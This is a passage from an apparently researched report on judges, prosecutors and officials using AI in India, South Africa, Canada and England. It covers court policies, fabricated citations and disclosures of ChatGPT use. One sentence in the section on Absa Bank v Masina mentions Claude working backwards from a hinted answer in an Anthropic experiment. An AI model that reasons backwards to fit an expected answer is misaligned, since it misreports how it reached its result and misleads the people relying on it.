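The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *India* reports that the country has no legislation on AI in courts, so individual High Courts set the rules. The Kerala High Court issued the first such policy in July 2025, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. It covers the state's district judiciary (the trial courts below the High Court) and the people who assist its judges. The judge in Vijayawada ran her search a month later, but the policy does not apply there because Vijayawada is in Andhra Pradesh.

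Kerala's judges may not use AI "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances," as quoted by News Arena India. They may use approved tools for the purposes they were supplied for. *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in a database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, adds that the policy prohibits unapproved tools, especially cloud-based ones, and that violations can bring disciplinary action. ChatGPT is cloud-based, so a Kerala trial judge could not repeat Munir's experiment without the High Court's approval.

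Kerala's record-keeping rule is the most useful of its rules for anyone who later wants to know how a judge reached a decision. Courts must keep a detailed audit of every instance of AI use, including the tool and how a person verified the output. Such an audit would already have answered the High Court's question to the Vijayawada judge. However, it depends on judges and staff reporting their own AI use, and the guideline as quoted does not give the parties a right to see it.

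In a November 2025 white paper, the Supreme Court's research center told judges and staff to verify any summary or list of precedents that AI produces. *Phantom Precedents*, an article on the student-edited law blog Law and Other Things, calls the white paper more of a suggestion than a rule because it has no means of enforcement.

Gujarat's High Court released a stricter and much longer policy on April 4, 2026. Prasad (2026), in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*, reports that it covers the state's judicial officers as well as court staff. The full text, published by the legal information site TaxGuru, bans using AI to "author, generate, or substantially compose" a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge." Judges in Gujarat therefore cannot rely on the usual defense of an AI draft, that a human checked it. The policy also bans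 using AI to summarize testimony or sort evidence, and prohibits anyone from entering the details of a pending case into a public chatbot.

The policy permits more uses than its tone suggests. A judge may use AI to find precedents and extract the principle each one decided, provided the judge checks the results against approved law reports. AI may improve the "language, structure, and clarity" of a draft judgment so long as the legal analysis remains the judge's own. It may also generate a structural outline for a judgment, which the judge must then fully review and rewrite.

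These permissions are hard to reconcile with the ban, which covers any use of AI in judicial reasoning, "directly or indirectly." An outline determines which issues the judge takes up and in what order, which can influence the decision. Polishing can also affect the reasoning, because a chatbot asked to make a paragraph clearer often returns a slightly different argument, and a tired judge may not notice.

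Gujarat's policy requires less record-keeping than Kerala's. An officer who uses AI for a research note, bench memo or legal brief must document that in the record, and assistants must tell the judge about any AI-assisted output. The duty to tell the judge would cover undisclosed use like the intern's in Neals' chambers. But the policy does not require anyone to tell the parties, and it does not make clear whether "the record" means the case file that they can inspect. Violating the policy counts as misconduct.

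Two days after Gujarat's policy came out, the Punjab and Haryana High Court, where Chitkara had printed ChatGPT's answer three years earlier, sent a letter to its district judges. ThePrint's *Punjab and Haryana HC bars judicial officers from using AI tools* (2026) dates it to Monday, April 6. The letter bars the judges from using ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or similar tools "for writing of judgements and legal research," as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Punjab Haryana High Court tells district court judges not to use AI*, and warns that the High Court will view any violation seriously. The quoted instruction lists no permitted uses and does not require judges to keep a record. On its face, it prohibits the case research that Gujarat allows, and it also seems to prohibit a district judge from asking ChatGPT the question Chitkara asked.

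LiveLaw's *AI Cannot Replace Judicial Verification* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh required judges to independently check every AI-generated citation before using it in an order, which implies that they may use AI to find citations. Verma (2026), in *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*, adds that the judge who writes an order is solely responsible for its accuracy. The rule as reported does not require judges to keep a record of what the tool produced. If the rule had applied to the judge in Vijayawada and she had followed it, the four false cases would not have reached her order.

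Trial judges may not have time to follow these rules. *Phantom Precedents* cites a study of more than 1,700 Indian district courts in which the median workload was 4,270 cases per judge per year, or about 17 for each of 250 working days. That workload gives judges a powerful reason to ask a chatbot for precedents and not look them up afterwards. Law and Other Things proposes software that would compare every citation in a lawyer's filing, including the quoted paragraph, with the legal databases and flag mismatches for the judge. This is sensible, but it would not have caught the Vijayawada citations, which never passed through a lawyer's filing, or, if the bank is right, the NCLT's. To catch those, courts would have to run the same check on their own draft orders.

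Pakistan's guidance comes from its Supreme Court. In *Ishfaq Ahmad v. Mushtaq Ahmad* (2025), the court held that AI cannot substitute for judicial decision-making and warned about bias in tools that assist with bail and sentencing, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI integration in Pakistan's criminal justice system* (2026). It also encouraged the development of clear guidelines, which would presumably be the source of any duty to keep records. But in another 2025 case, *Abdul Salam Khan v. Bank Al-Habib*, the court described efficient case management with AI tools as a constitutional responsibility.

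An older rule in Pakistan's criminal procedure code may be harder to reconcile with AI drafts, because it requires the presiding judge to write or dictate a judgment and to sign it. A judge who signs a chatbot's text has arguably neither written nor dictated it, although the same could be said of a judge who signs a clerk's draft.

### What a litigant can contest

The man to whom Chitkara refused bail could read the question put to ChatGPT and object that it assumed "the assailants assaulted with cruelty" while the trial was still going on. In Munir's case, the complainant's lawyer could check every statement of law in the printed answers and point out the chatbot's errors. Neither litigant would have gained much, because both judges had declared that the answers played no part in the decision. An appeal court could remove ChatGPT's text and the reasons would still stand. Any objection would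 also have come too late to influence the ruling, because the exchanges appeared in the orders themselves, apparently without either judge first inviting the lawyers to comment.

The defendants in Vijayawada had a much more effective complaint, but only by luck, because their lawyer could show that four cases cited in the order did not exist. Proving how the cases got there took a demand from the High Court, and a litigant has no power to make one. If the AI tool had returned four genuine precedents, the defendants could have attacked the order's reasoning but would have had no cause to ask where the order came from.

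Disclosure therefore helps a litigant only if it covers material the judge relied on. In the 2023 orders, the judges disclosed the exchanges in full, but only for uses they described as irrelevant to the outcome. It would be more useful to tell the parties, before the ruling, what the judge or clerk had asked and which parts of the draft drew on the answer. Kerala's audit would provide some of this information if the parties could read it.

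The outright bans probably make such disclosure less likely. A district judge in Punjab who now did what Chitkara did in 2023 would be publishing proof of a violation, while a colleague who had a chatbot draft the whole order, checked the citations and didn't disclose it would be very unlikely to be caught.

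## Case reports from courts in other countries

In South Africa, Canada and England, the public has learned about AI use in judgments either because a reader could not find a cited case or because the judge volunteered that a chatbot had helped. In the cases with false citations, AI use is mostly inferred, because nobody has made the judge explain it in public. Voluntary disclosure makes the use certain, but the judge decides how much to describe.

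### An invented authority in a school dispute

A divorced couple in Johannesburg disagreed over whether their two children could stay at a private school. Their 2019 divorce settlement required the father to pay the fees. He stopped paying in March 2025, and the school ended the children's enrolment contract that October. In November he asked the High Court to move them to a public school. An acting judge (usually a practising lawyer who sits as a judge for a limited time) refused in December and ordered him to keep the children at the private school.

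The father applied for permission to appeal, which automatically suspended the order. The mother then asked the acting judge to enforce it in the meantime. South African law allows this only if the circumstances are exceptional, the party seeking enforcement will suffer irreparable harm without it, and the other party will not suffer irreparable harm from it. On March 24, 2026, the acting judge ruled for the mother in a judgment that contained the false citations. The ruling on the father's next appeal, *FJL v TGO* (Wright, 2026), does not name the acting judge, but *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment* (Broughton, 2026) identifies him as Themba Khaba.

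Khaba cited a nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA [2023] 4 All SA 289 (C)", in five paragraphs. The citation has the year, volume, law report, page and court in the right order but misspells the carmaker's name. Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026), which summarizes a story in the newspaper Rapport, reports that he cited the case to support the finding that emotional and developmental damage to children is irreparable. The law did not let him enforce the order without a finding of irreparable harm.

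The invented case was exposed by its name. The father's lawyers wondered why a car manufacturer would be in a case about harm to children, searched for it, and found only a tax dispute between Volkswagen and the South African revenue service. An invented case called *Lubbe v Lubbe* would have looked like any other family case and might well have gone unnoticed.

Shortly before the appeal hearing in May, the father's lawyers gave the court a list of errors in Khaba's judgment. A court researcher and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed the list, and the mother's lawyers agreed that it was accurate. Judge Ingrid Opperman, one of the three appeal judges, included the list in a separate opinion. She refers to 11 errors, but the list has 12 entries.

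| Kind of error | Entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real case, wrong citation | 8 | The citation given for *Tyte Security Services*, a decision on enforcing orders during an appeal, belongs to *Masako v Masako* |
| Real case, wrong quotation or source | 3 | Words attributed to *S v Smith*, from 2012, come from two other judgments |
| No such case | 1 | *Lubbe* |

The errors are concentrated in paragraphs 67 to 76 of the judgment, and nine of those ten paragraphs contain at least one. The cases cited there suggest that Khaba was setting out the law on enforcement. Someone who searched for the case names could eventually have found most of the real decisions. But Khaba twice cited the wrong one of two judgments called *Knoop v Gupta*. He cited it on exceptional circumstances and the prospects of an appeal, neither of which it deals with.

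Opperman reconsidered the enforcement question using real authorities and also found irreparable harm. She relied on facts about these two children. They had attended the school since they were about three and four, and had never had lessons in Afrikaans, the language the public school would have taught them in. The boy was in his last year of primary school, so he would have changed schools twice in two years. Khaba may have relied on some of the same facts. *Lubbe* also gave the impression that a court had already settled the point for children in general, which would make the evidence about these two seem less important.

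Wright, writing for himself and the third judge, also thought Khaba's order was correct and declined to discuss AI. The father lost the appeal, and Opperman referred Khaba's conduct to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers.

Before any of this came out, the local news site Joburg ETC had reported the March judgment as ordinary law, telling readers that one parent cannot unilaterally downgrade a child's lifestyle against the child's interests. That may be good law, but a parent who read the article had no reason to doubt the legal authorities the judgment cited.

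### How strong the inference of AI use is

Khaba has not publicly admitted or denied using AI. Opperman wrote that AI was "the most plausible explanation," certainly for *Lubbe*, but expressly made no finding that he had used it. She did not ask him, because she thought a private discussion between judges would be improper and that he should answer to a professional body.

The inference is strong for *Lubbe* but much weaker for the rest of the list, because people often copy citation numbers wrongly. One of Khaba's stranger errors, a case he called *WCJ v PSJ*, seems to have a human source. According to Legalbrief, the father's lawyers could not find the case anywhere. Opperman lists it as *CJW v SJP* and notes that an earlier, genuine judgment had already mixed up the initials.

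Part of the false quotation from *S v Smith* comes from a Johannesburg judgment of November 20, 2025, only four months before Khaba's. That judgment was probably too recent to be in a chatbot's training data, so whoever prepared the draft either used a tool that could search recent cases or had the text in front of them. A careless person with several documents open could have made this mistake without AI, but it is harder to see how that person would have come up with *Lubbe*.

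Khaba's judgment also contained false statements about the case itself. It attributed some of the incorrect references to K. Mitchell, the junior of the mother's two advocates, but both sides agree that she supplied none of them.

A false record of who cited what is hard to explain as a copying error. Like the invented declarations in Judge Wingate's Mississippi order, it misdescribed the judge's own proceedings. It also put Mitchell's reputation at stake, which gave the winning side an unusual reason to help expose the errors.

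The father's side also ran the judgment through software meant to detect AI use, which reported a "high risk in terms of citation integrity," according to Legalbrief. This adds little, because everyone already agreed that the citations were bad, and bad citations do not show whether a person or AI wrote them.

The law firm Webber Wentzel explains in *The right to a human judge* that South African law keeps judges' deliberations confidential and provides no way to make them disclose how they drafted a judgment. Courts also presume that judges honour their oath unless someone produces cogent evidence that they did not. The best evidence would be in the confidential drafts, so a litigant can rarely prove that a judge relied on AI. In the Vijayawada land case, by contrast, the High Court ordered the trial judge to explain herself, and she admitted using an AI tool.

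Opperman found no reported case from Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had used AI to reason or to decide the outcome. By then, Neals and Wingate had admitted that their staff used AI to prepare faulty rulings, but in letters prompted by a senator, which a search of law reports would easily miss.

### Two decisions in Quebec

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited case law that does not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes the case as a commercial fraud case in the province's Superior Court, with a judgment of more than $120 million. The defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. National Magazine calls this the first such allegation about a Canadian court decision.

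Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. It is much easier to check whether the cited decisions exist, because anyone can look up the Supreme Court's rulings. Defendants who owe that much money also have a strong reason to pay a lawyer to check.

David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia who has dealt with invented citations from lawyers, told the magazine that the leaders of the court involved would normally handle a problem like this. If so, the court may not make any explanation public. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode added urgency to the judiciary's work on guidelines for judges, which came out that September.

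The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) acknowledges that by 2024 several of the court's judges were already using generative AI tools personally, "without institutional oversight." This makes AI use in the fraud case more plausible, but it is weak evidence about any individual judge.

The other Quebec decision came from an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose rulings bind the parties. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Superior Court set aside the arbitrator's award, whose reasoning appeared to rest on several nonexistent cases and scholarly works. According to the University of Ottawa, the court inferred from those references that the arbitrator may have used AI. Opperman mentions a similar South African dispute, in which the chair of a municipal disciplinary hearing cited authorities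 that did not exist.

### Judges who disclosed their use of ChatGPT

Lord Justice Colin Birss, of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law while drafting a judgment. He called the tool "jolly useful." Opperman's opinion treats this as acceptable help with drafting because Birss checked the material and did not let ChatGPT decide anything.

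The line between drafting and deciding is less clear than she suggests. A summary of the law is part of a judgment's reasons, and a losing party may want to appeal because the summary is wrong or leaves something out. Birss was in a good position to notice such a mistake if he already knew the field, but a judge who asks for a summary because the field is unfamiliar is much less likely to notice one.

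In January 2025, a South African judge, E. Bezuidenhout, used ChatGPT to check lawyers' citations and described the result in the judgment. The lawyers in *Mavundla v MEC* had cited nine cases, only two of which existed. The trainee who did the research denied using ChatGPT. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) describes how Bezuidenhout typed one of the doubtful citations into ChatGPT, which wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant. It also confirmed another case that the court could not find, and supplied the name of its supposed judge.

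Bezuidenhout did not use these answers as authority, and the disclosure describes a test of the tool, not an AI draft. The test shows why a judge should not check one chatbot's citations by asking another. Newer tools that search legal databases will probably do better than the ChatGPT of early 2025, but opening the cited case is still safer.

In August 2026, Judge J. Wentzel-Thompson disclosed using ChatGPT in *Absa Bank v Masina*. The bank wanted to repossess a Mercedes-Benz van because the buyer, Masina, was R98,204.30 behind on his payments. Masina replied that he had made manual payments after a debit order stopped, and that the bank had never credited them. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile the payments Masina said he had made, and included the result in the judgment.

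The judge introduced the reconciliation with the words "I must disclose" and attributed it to "Chat GBT" (sic). The judge added, "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate." The judge found that the bank had credited the manual payments, and ordered Masina to return the van.

ChatGPT's work here concerned the main factual dispute, whereas Chitkara and Munir had printed answers that they said played no part in their decisions. The wording of the request could matter, because a model asked to reconcile two sets of figures may force them to match, much as Claude sometimes worked backwards from a hinted answer in Anthropic's experiment. Arthur Goldstuck, a South African technology analyst, told Mawson that AI can be valuable for this kind of task if the judge checks the original records, including for anything the AI left out. If ChatGPT had left out a payment,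 the omission would have hurt Masina, and a judge who checked only the lines ChatGPT had produced would not have found it.

Wentzel-Thompson's disclosure shows readers which part of the reasoning to examine. Masina could compare that part line by line with his own payment records, but only after losing the case, unless the judge had also raised it with the parties beforehand.

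## Decisions by prosecutors, tax officers and other officials

Officials decide far more cases than judges do, and far fewer people read their reasons. A visa officer or tax assessor works through files in bulk and may explain a decision in one paragraph. Usually no opposing lawyer gets a copy. In most of the court cases so far, the losing side found the false citations by reading the decision, but someone who is refused a visa may not have the full reasons to read. (Policy reports with invented references are a separate problem, since they don't decide anything about a particular person.)

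In Canadian immigration cases, the refusal letter gives the outcome, but applicants have to request the file notes that contain the officer's reasoning, according to Immergity Insights' *When IRCC Gets It Wrong*, a guide from an immigration consultant's website. The guide gives a 15-day deadline for taking a refusal to the Federal Court, so some applicants probably have to decide whether to sue before they see that reasoning.

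Officials had software to help them write reasons before they had chatbots. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes Chinook, a tool that helps officers handling large numbers of visa applications to review information, organize files and prepare reasons. An AI draft may therefore replace less individually written text in visa decisions than in judges' decisions. The draft could well be longer and more specific than the text it replaces, and so look more carefully considered.

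### A decision to prosecute a child

In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides whether to charge people suspected of serious crimes. A prosecutor considers whether the evidence is strong enough and whether a prosecution is in the public interest, and writes down the reasons. The suspect does not normally receive this record.

*R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2026) concerns a boy, now 14, whom the CPS charged with raping a younger child when he was 11. According to the High Court's judgment, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the CPS decided to charge him in October 2025, and his solicitors asked for a review of that decision in February 2026. On April 21, a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, decided that the case should continue and compiled the written record. The Chief Crown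 Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

The boy's lawyers brought their claim before they had seen the record. The High Court's *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (2026) shows that the claim was under way by July 15 and that they were arguing the CPS had failed to consider relevant factors. The CPS emailed them the record on October 7, less than two weeks before the hearing. Once they had it, one of their original complaints no longer applied, but they found a new one.

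The record cited three times a Court of Appeal decision, "R v J [2024] EWCA Crim 3529," which does not exist. In a witness statement on October 15, Dhillon said this was an error and she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. In *JTB*, the Lords held that children aged 10 to 13 could no longer defend themselves by arguing that they had not known their act was seriously wrong. The names are similar, but the year, court and case number are different. Someone who misremembered a case's name would not normally produce a complete modern citation for it.

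The lawyers responded the next day by applying to add a ground to their claim. They argued that the legal principles Dhillon had attributed to *R v J* were not in *JTB* either, were contrary to CPS guidance, and were wrong in law. If the principles were not in *JTB*, the correction had replaced an invented case with a real one that did not support the text, which is also a fabricated authority.

EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) notes that the judgment does not mention AI. The claim that AI was involved comes from The Guardian, which reported on November 3 that it understood an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the false case. The CPS told the newspaper that the error arose from "conducting legal research using the internet." That statement does not admit that AI was involved, but it is consistent with The Guardian's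 account, which also fits the facts.

There is no evidence that AI wrote the rest of the record. It is unclear whether the summary supplied only the citation or the legal principles too. If it supplied the principles, the prosecutor got the statement of the law from software, and citing a real case afterwards would not change that.

The CPS also told The Guardian that it has a strict policy under which staff do not use AI to make legal decisions and must check its output for accuracy. But search engines now show AI summaries above the ordinary results by default, so a prosecutor can use generative AI without choosing to. Staff could follow a rule about which chatbots they may open and still use AI in this way.

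### Why the High Court let the decision stand

The judges, Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall, called Dhillon's explanation "unsatisfactory." They asked whether it mattered to the outcome of the boy's challenge, and wrote, "Our firm answer is no." *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes their reasoning. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether any of the principles in the record was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance, and that several of them were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others, so they held the new ground "unarguable." They allowed two other grounds to proceed to a full decision, then rejected both. The trial stayed on the youth court's list for November 6.

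This is hard to fault if the only issue is whether the record stated the law correctly, but it leaves open whether the two signatures showed that anyone had checked the decision. Nobody can have read *R v J*, because it does not exist. Dhillon relied on it three times, and her superior confirmed the decision, apparently without anyone looking the case up. Brian Flanagan, a law professor at Maynooth University who studies judges' use of AI, told The Guardian that using a nonexistent source to argue for prosecuting a child was "a serious failure."

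Challenges to a decision to prosecute rarely succeed, although the courts treat children somewhat differently, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Challenging the decision to prosecute a 10 year old*. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2011) summarizes a 2011 case in which the High Court quashed a decision to prosecute a 14-year-old girl. Child-protection agencies had warned that prosecution was not in the interests of the children involved, and it was unclear whether the prosecutor had properly considered the warning.

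The prosecutor lost the 2011 case because of a gap in the reasoning. An AI draft would be unlikely to leave that kind of gap. If a prosecutor asks a chatbot for a decision that covers every factor in the guidance, it will write a paragraph on each, including the agencies' warning if that is in the file. The record would then look complete even if the prosecutor had never considered the warning.

The CPS had a similar problem in another 2026 case, an extradition appeal. Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026) reports that the CPS accepted generative AI was the likely source of fictitious authorities cited in that case. The citations were in legal arguments to a court rather than in a decision, and the mistakes were discovered before the hearing. By contrast, *R v J* was in the boy's file for more than five months before anyone outside the CPS could look it up.

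*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by the barrister Matthew Lee, lists 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed British incidents. By his provisional count, 64% concern people representing themselves and 18% concern lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures are not comparative error rates. He told The Guardian that the real total could be much higher, since the lower courts leave many rulings unpublished. The undercount must be larger for charging records, which the public sees only if a defendant obtains one and goes to court.

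### The Buckeye Trust order

India's income tax system has produced two cases at different levels, one from an appeal tribunal and the other from an assessing officer.

In March 2018, a man transferred assets worth about 6.69 billion rupees, mostly interests in partnerships, to Buckeye Trust, a private family trust. Indian law taxes such a gift unless the trust exists solely for the giver's relatives, and this trust's deed let the trustee add people who were not relatives. In 2021, a tax officer accepted the trust's declaration that it had no taxable income. In 2024, a more senior official ordered a new assessment, and the trust appealed to the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal.

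The tribunal's Bengaluru bench ruled against the trust on December 30, 2024, relying on four judgments. According to SpicyIP's *Phantom Precedents: When AI Hallucinations Invade Judicial Reasoning* (2025), two were wholly invented, one combined an invented name with the citation of a different case, and the fourth was a real case about something else. Singh (2025) reported in the Hindustan Times that none of the four existed.

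One issue was whether an interest in a partnership counts as "shares," which the relevant tax provision covers. According to *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT*, a summary of the order on a tax-law website, the tribunal reasoned that it does. The tribunal relied partly on the everyday meaning of the word, explaining that "sharing" refers to giving out portions of something among several people. That is an odd way to read a tax statute when billions of rupees depend on it. The explanation sounds a lot like a chatbot's answer, but a person could have written it.

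Eight days after the ruling, the tribunal withdrew the whole order on its own initiative because of "certain inadvertent errors," which it did not identify. It set a new hearing for February 2025. At the time, one of the judicial members responsible for the withdrawn order planned to rehear the appeal.

The trust complained to the Karnataka High Court that AI appeared to have driven the first order and that the same member might be biased (*Buckeye Trust v. Registrar, ITAT (Karnataka High Court)*, 2025). The High Court halted the hearing while the tribunal's president considered a transfer. The president moved the case to other members, and in September 2025 the High Court closed the petition without deciding whether anyone had used AI. Nobody involved in the first order has publicly explained where the cases it cited came from.

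The trust lost again before the new members in February 2026. In *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2* (2026), the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal held only that the senior official had been entitled to reopen the assessment, because the tax officer had not made the necessary inquiries. The tribunal did not hold that a partnership interest is a share, and left the trust free to argue at the new assessment that it owes nothing. The withdrawal therefore had some practical value for the trust.

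The tax officer's 2021 assessment, which nobody has linked to AI, was one paragraph long. The tribunal called it "cryptic, unreasoned" and wrote that "reasoning is the heart of an order, without which the Order is lifeless." It then read the notices the officer had sent the trust and found that he had never asked about the transfer.

Today an officer could have a chatbot expand that paragraph into several pages of respectable reasons without making any further inquiries. The senior official might then have seen no reason to reopen the file. The tribunal's method would still work on such a draft, but only if someone were suspicious enough to read the notices, which show what the officer asked however well the decision is written.

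### The KMG Wires assessment

The company KMG Wires declared an income of 3.09 crore rupees for the 2023–24 assessment year. In March 2025, India's National Faceless Assessment Centre, which deals with taxpayers electronically so they never meet the officer, assessed it at 27.91 crore. The Bombay High Court cancelled the assessment that October. Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) includes the full order.

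About nine-tenths of the increase came from loans that the company's directors had made to it. The officer treated the highest balance of these loans as income, including money the company already owed when the year began. To justify including that opening balance, the officer cited three court decisions that do not exist. The company's lawyer told the court that several High Courts, including Bombay's own, had held the opposite.

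The rest of the increase came from purchases the officer refused to accept, mainly on the grounds that the supplier had not answered a notice. The supplier had replied 19 days before the assessment, confirming the purchases and sending about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and other documents. The tax department admitted that the officer appeared to have overlooked the reply. The error could have happened without AI, but it lowers the chance that anyone checked the rest of the assessment carefully.

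While the case was pending, the department issued a correction for the three false citations and argued that the loans were still taxable. The High Court nevertheless quashed the assessment, the tax demand and a related penalty notice, because the officer had ignored the supplier's reply, had never warned the company about the loan calculation or shown how it worked, and had relied on nonexistent decisions. The judges did not say whether the false citations alone would have been enough to quash the assessment.

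ThePrint and LiveLaw's *'Don't Blindly Trust AI'; Bombay High Court Quashes Income Tax Assessment* both describe the decisions as AI-generated. The High Court came close to saying so when it warned officials not to rely blindly on AI results, "otherwise mistakes like the present one creep in." But it also wrote that the department had to show where the decisions had come from, and the order records no answer.

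The judges sent the case back and ordered the officer to issue a new notice setting out the proposed additions, hold a personal hearing, and write a reasoned order by the end of 2025. If the officer planned to rely on any court decisions, the company had to receive at least seven days' notice so that it could respond.

Under that last instruction, an opponent reads the authorities before an official decision is final, which does not usually happen. This takes very little effort. The company's lawyer would have found the three false cases within the week, and the boy's lawyers in England would presumably have found *R v J* just as quickly. The instruction does not address AI reasoning that cites no cases.

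The High Court expressly made no finding about whether the extra tax was due, whereas the English judges mainly asked whether the prosecutor's statements of law were right. The boy's case might have ended differently under the Indian approach. The Supreme Court of India was similarly strict in the Essel insolvency case, where it set aside two tribunal decisions "to affirm and maintain the integrity of the adjudication."

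### A Canadian refusal with the wrong job

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist working at McMaster University. Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of aging from Sorbonne University, according to Powell (2026), who answers readers' immigration questions in the Jamaica Gleaner. The refusal letter said her duties did not match the occupation in her application. It described them as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting," as quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

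In the letter, the department also disclosed that it had used generative AI to help process the application. It added that an officer had verified all the generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Toronto Star, which broke the story, believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. Adé's lawyer said that the software had somehow "hallucinated my client's job description."

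He may be right, but there are other explanations. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, notes that the department had assessed Adé against a completely different occupation code from the one she had used. The wiring duties may accurately describe somebody else's job and have reached her file because a person or a program entered the wrong code or mixed up two applicants. The officer's notes might show what happened.

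Whatever caused the mistake, the assurance about verification is hard to believe. Anyone who compared the letter with the application would have seen that the duties listed, which included building robot panels, were not those of an immunologist. The conclusion did follow from those duties, so perhaps the officer checked only the reasoning and whether the text read well.

The assurance that AI had not made the decision is also doubtful if AI wrote the job description. Adé was refused because her listed duties did not match her occupation, so once the officer accepted the false duties, there was little left to decide. The judgment would then have been delegated to AI, even though an officer formally made the decision and no software recommended a refusal. An official summary of what AI did can be accurate on both of these points and still mislead the applicant.

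The disclosure still had some value, because without that paragraph the letter would have looked like an ordinary clerical error. The disclosure gave Adé's lawyer a reason to blame software and ask what the officer had seen, and it made a single refusal national news.

In a more recent Canadian case, a refugee adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation to remove the status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016 (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). The citation could have come from AI or from careless copying. A Federal Court judge found that the error undermined the decision, and took it more seriously than the High Court took the error in the English boy's case.

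### What officials may use and what they must check

Britain has no statute specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory or systematic training, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *United Kingdom*. Guidance from individual bodies fills some of the gap. The CPS's AI vision of June 2025, as summarized by EconoTimes, requires an "appropriately qualified and trained" person to check AI output and makes a named individual responsible for each use. Dhillon was a senior prosecutor, so she and her superior were qualified. After its internal review, the CPS concluded more specifically that staff must cite case law from trusted legal sources.

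The CPS also gives staff approved tools. In 2024, more than 400 staff tried Microsoft Copilot for work such as summarizing case notes and preparing internal documents, according to Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence*. A summary of case notes can shape a charging decision before anyone starts to write it, and a prosecutor who reads only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out.

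A newer tool drafts letters and emails. The Crown Prosecution Service's official description, *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, says the tool fills a template with draft text, which a person then reviews and finalizes before further layers of approval. The description is public, but the recipient of a particular letter cannot tell from it whether software drafted that letter.

The CPS deletes the generated text once the correspondence is complete. This protects personal information and probably does no harm when the text is a routine letter. Deleting the draft of a decision would destroy the best evidence of how much the official had changed. If the AI draft and the signed version are identical, a reviewer has good reason to ask what the official contributed. Kerala's courts, by contrast, must keep an audit of each use of AI.

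British police have had to pause some uses of AI in court cases. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* distinguishes between reading an AI document to see whether it seems reasonable and comparing it with the underlying evidence, which provides much more protection. The distinction applies equally to prosecutors and visa officers, but most of the official assurances of "human review" do not specify which kind they mean. Reading the document takes a few minutes, while comparing it with the evidence can take nearly as long as writing it, which removes much of the reason for using AI.

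The pressure to choose the quicker check will probably grow. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* describes a significant rise in demand and greater pressure on prosecutors. Police are testing AI tools in 2026 to prepare and quality-check case files, with a national rollout planned for 2027. A prosecutor may then receive an AI-prepared file, read an AI summary of it, and research the law with a tool that generates an answer.

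Canada's immigration department has a stricter written rule. According to Immigration News Canada (2026), the department's AI strategy bans "black box" models, meaning systems whose logic nobody can explain or reproduce. Read literally, this would exclude the large language models behind today's chatbots, since researchers can trace only parts of how they produce an answer. The department evidently did not read it that way when it sent Adé's letter. Immigration News Canada tells applicants that the rule entitles them to a meaningful explanation if the department refuses them, but the explanation Adé received was about someone else's work.

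## What appeal courts and disciplinary bodies did about these decisions

When a decision turns out to cite cases that do not exist, the losing side usually asks a higher court to set it aside, and the winning side argues that the result was right anyway. Higher courts have agreed with each side in different cases.

The winning side relies on the materiality test, under which an error undoes a decision only if it could have affected the outcome. Under the opposing voidness rule, fabricated authority undoes the decision even if the outcome was correct.

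### Courts that undid the decision

The Supreme Court of India adopted the strictest version of the voidness rule in July 2026, in the Essel insolvency case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*. Thyagarajan, in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments*, quotes the judges as holding that a decision based on fake material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and that courts must set it aside if even "an iota" of such material enters the decision-making process. The judges compared fake precedents to a release of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984.

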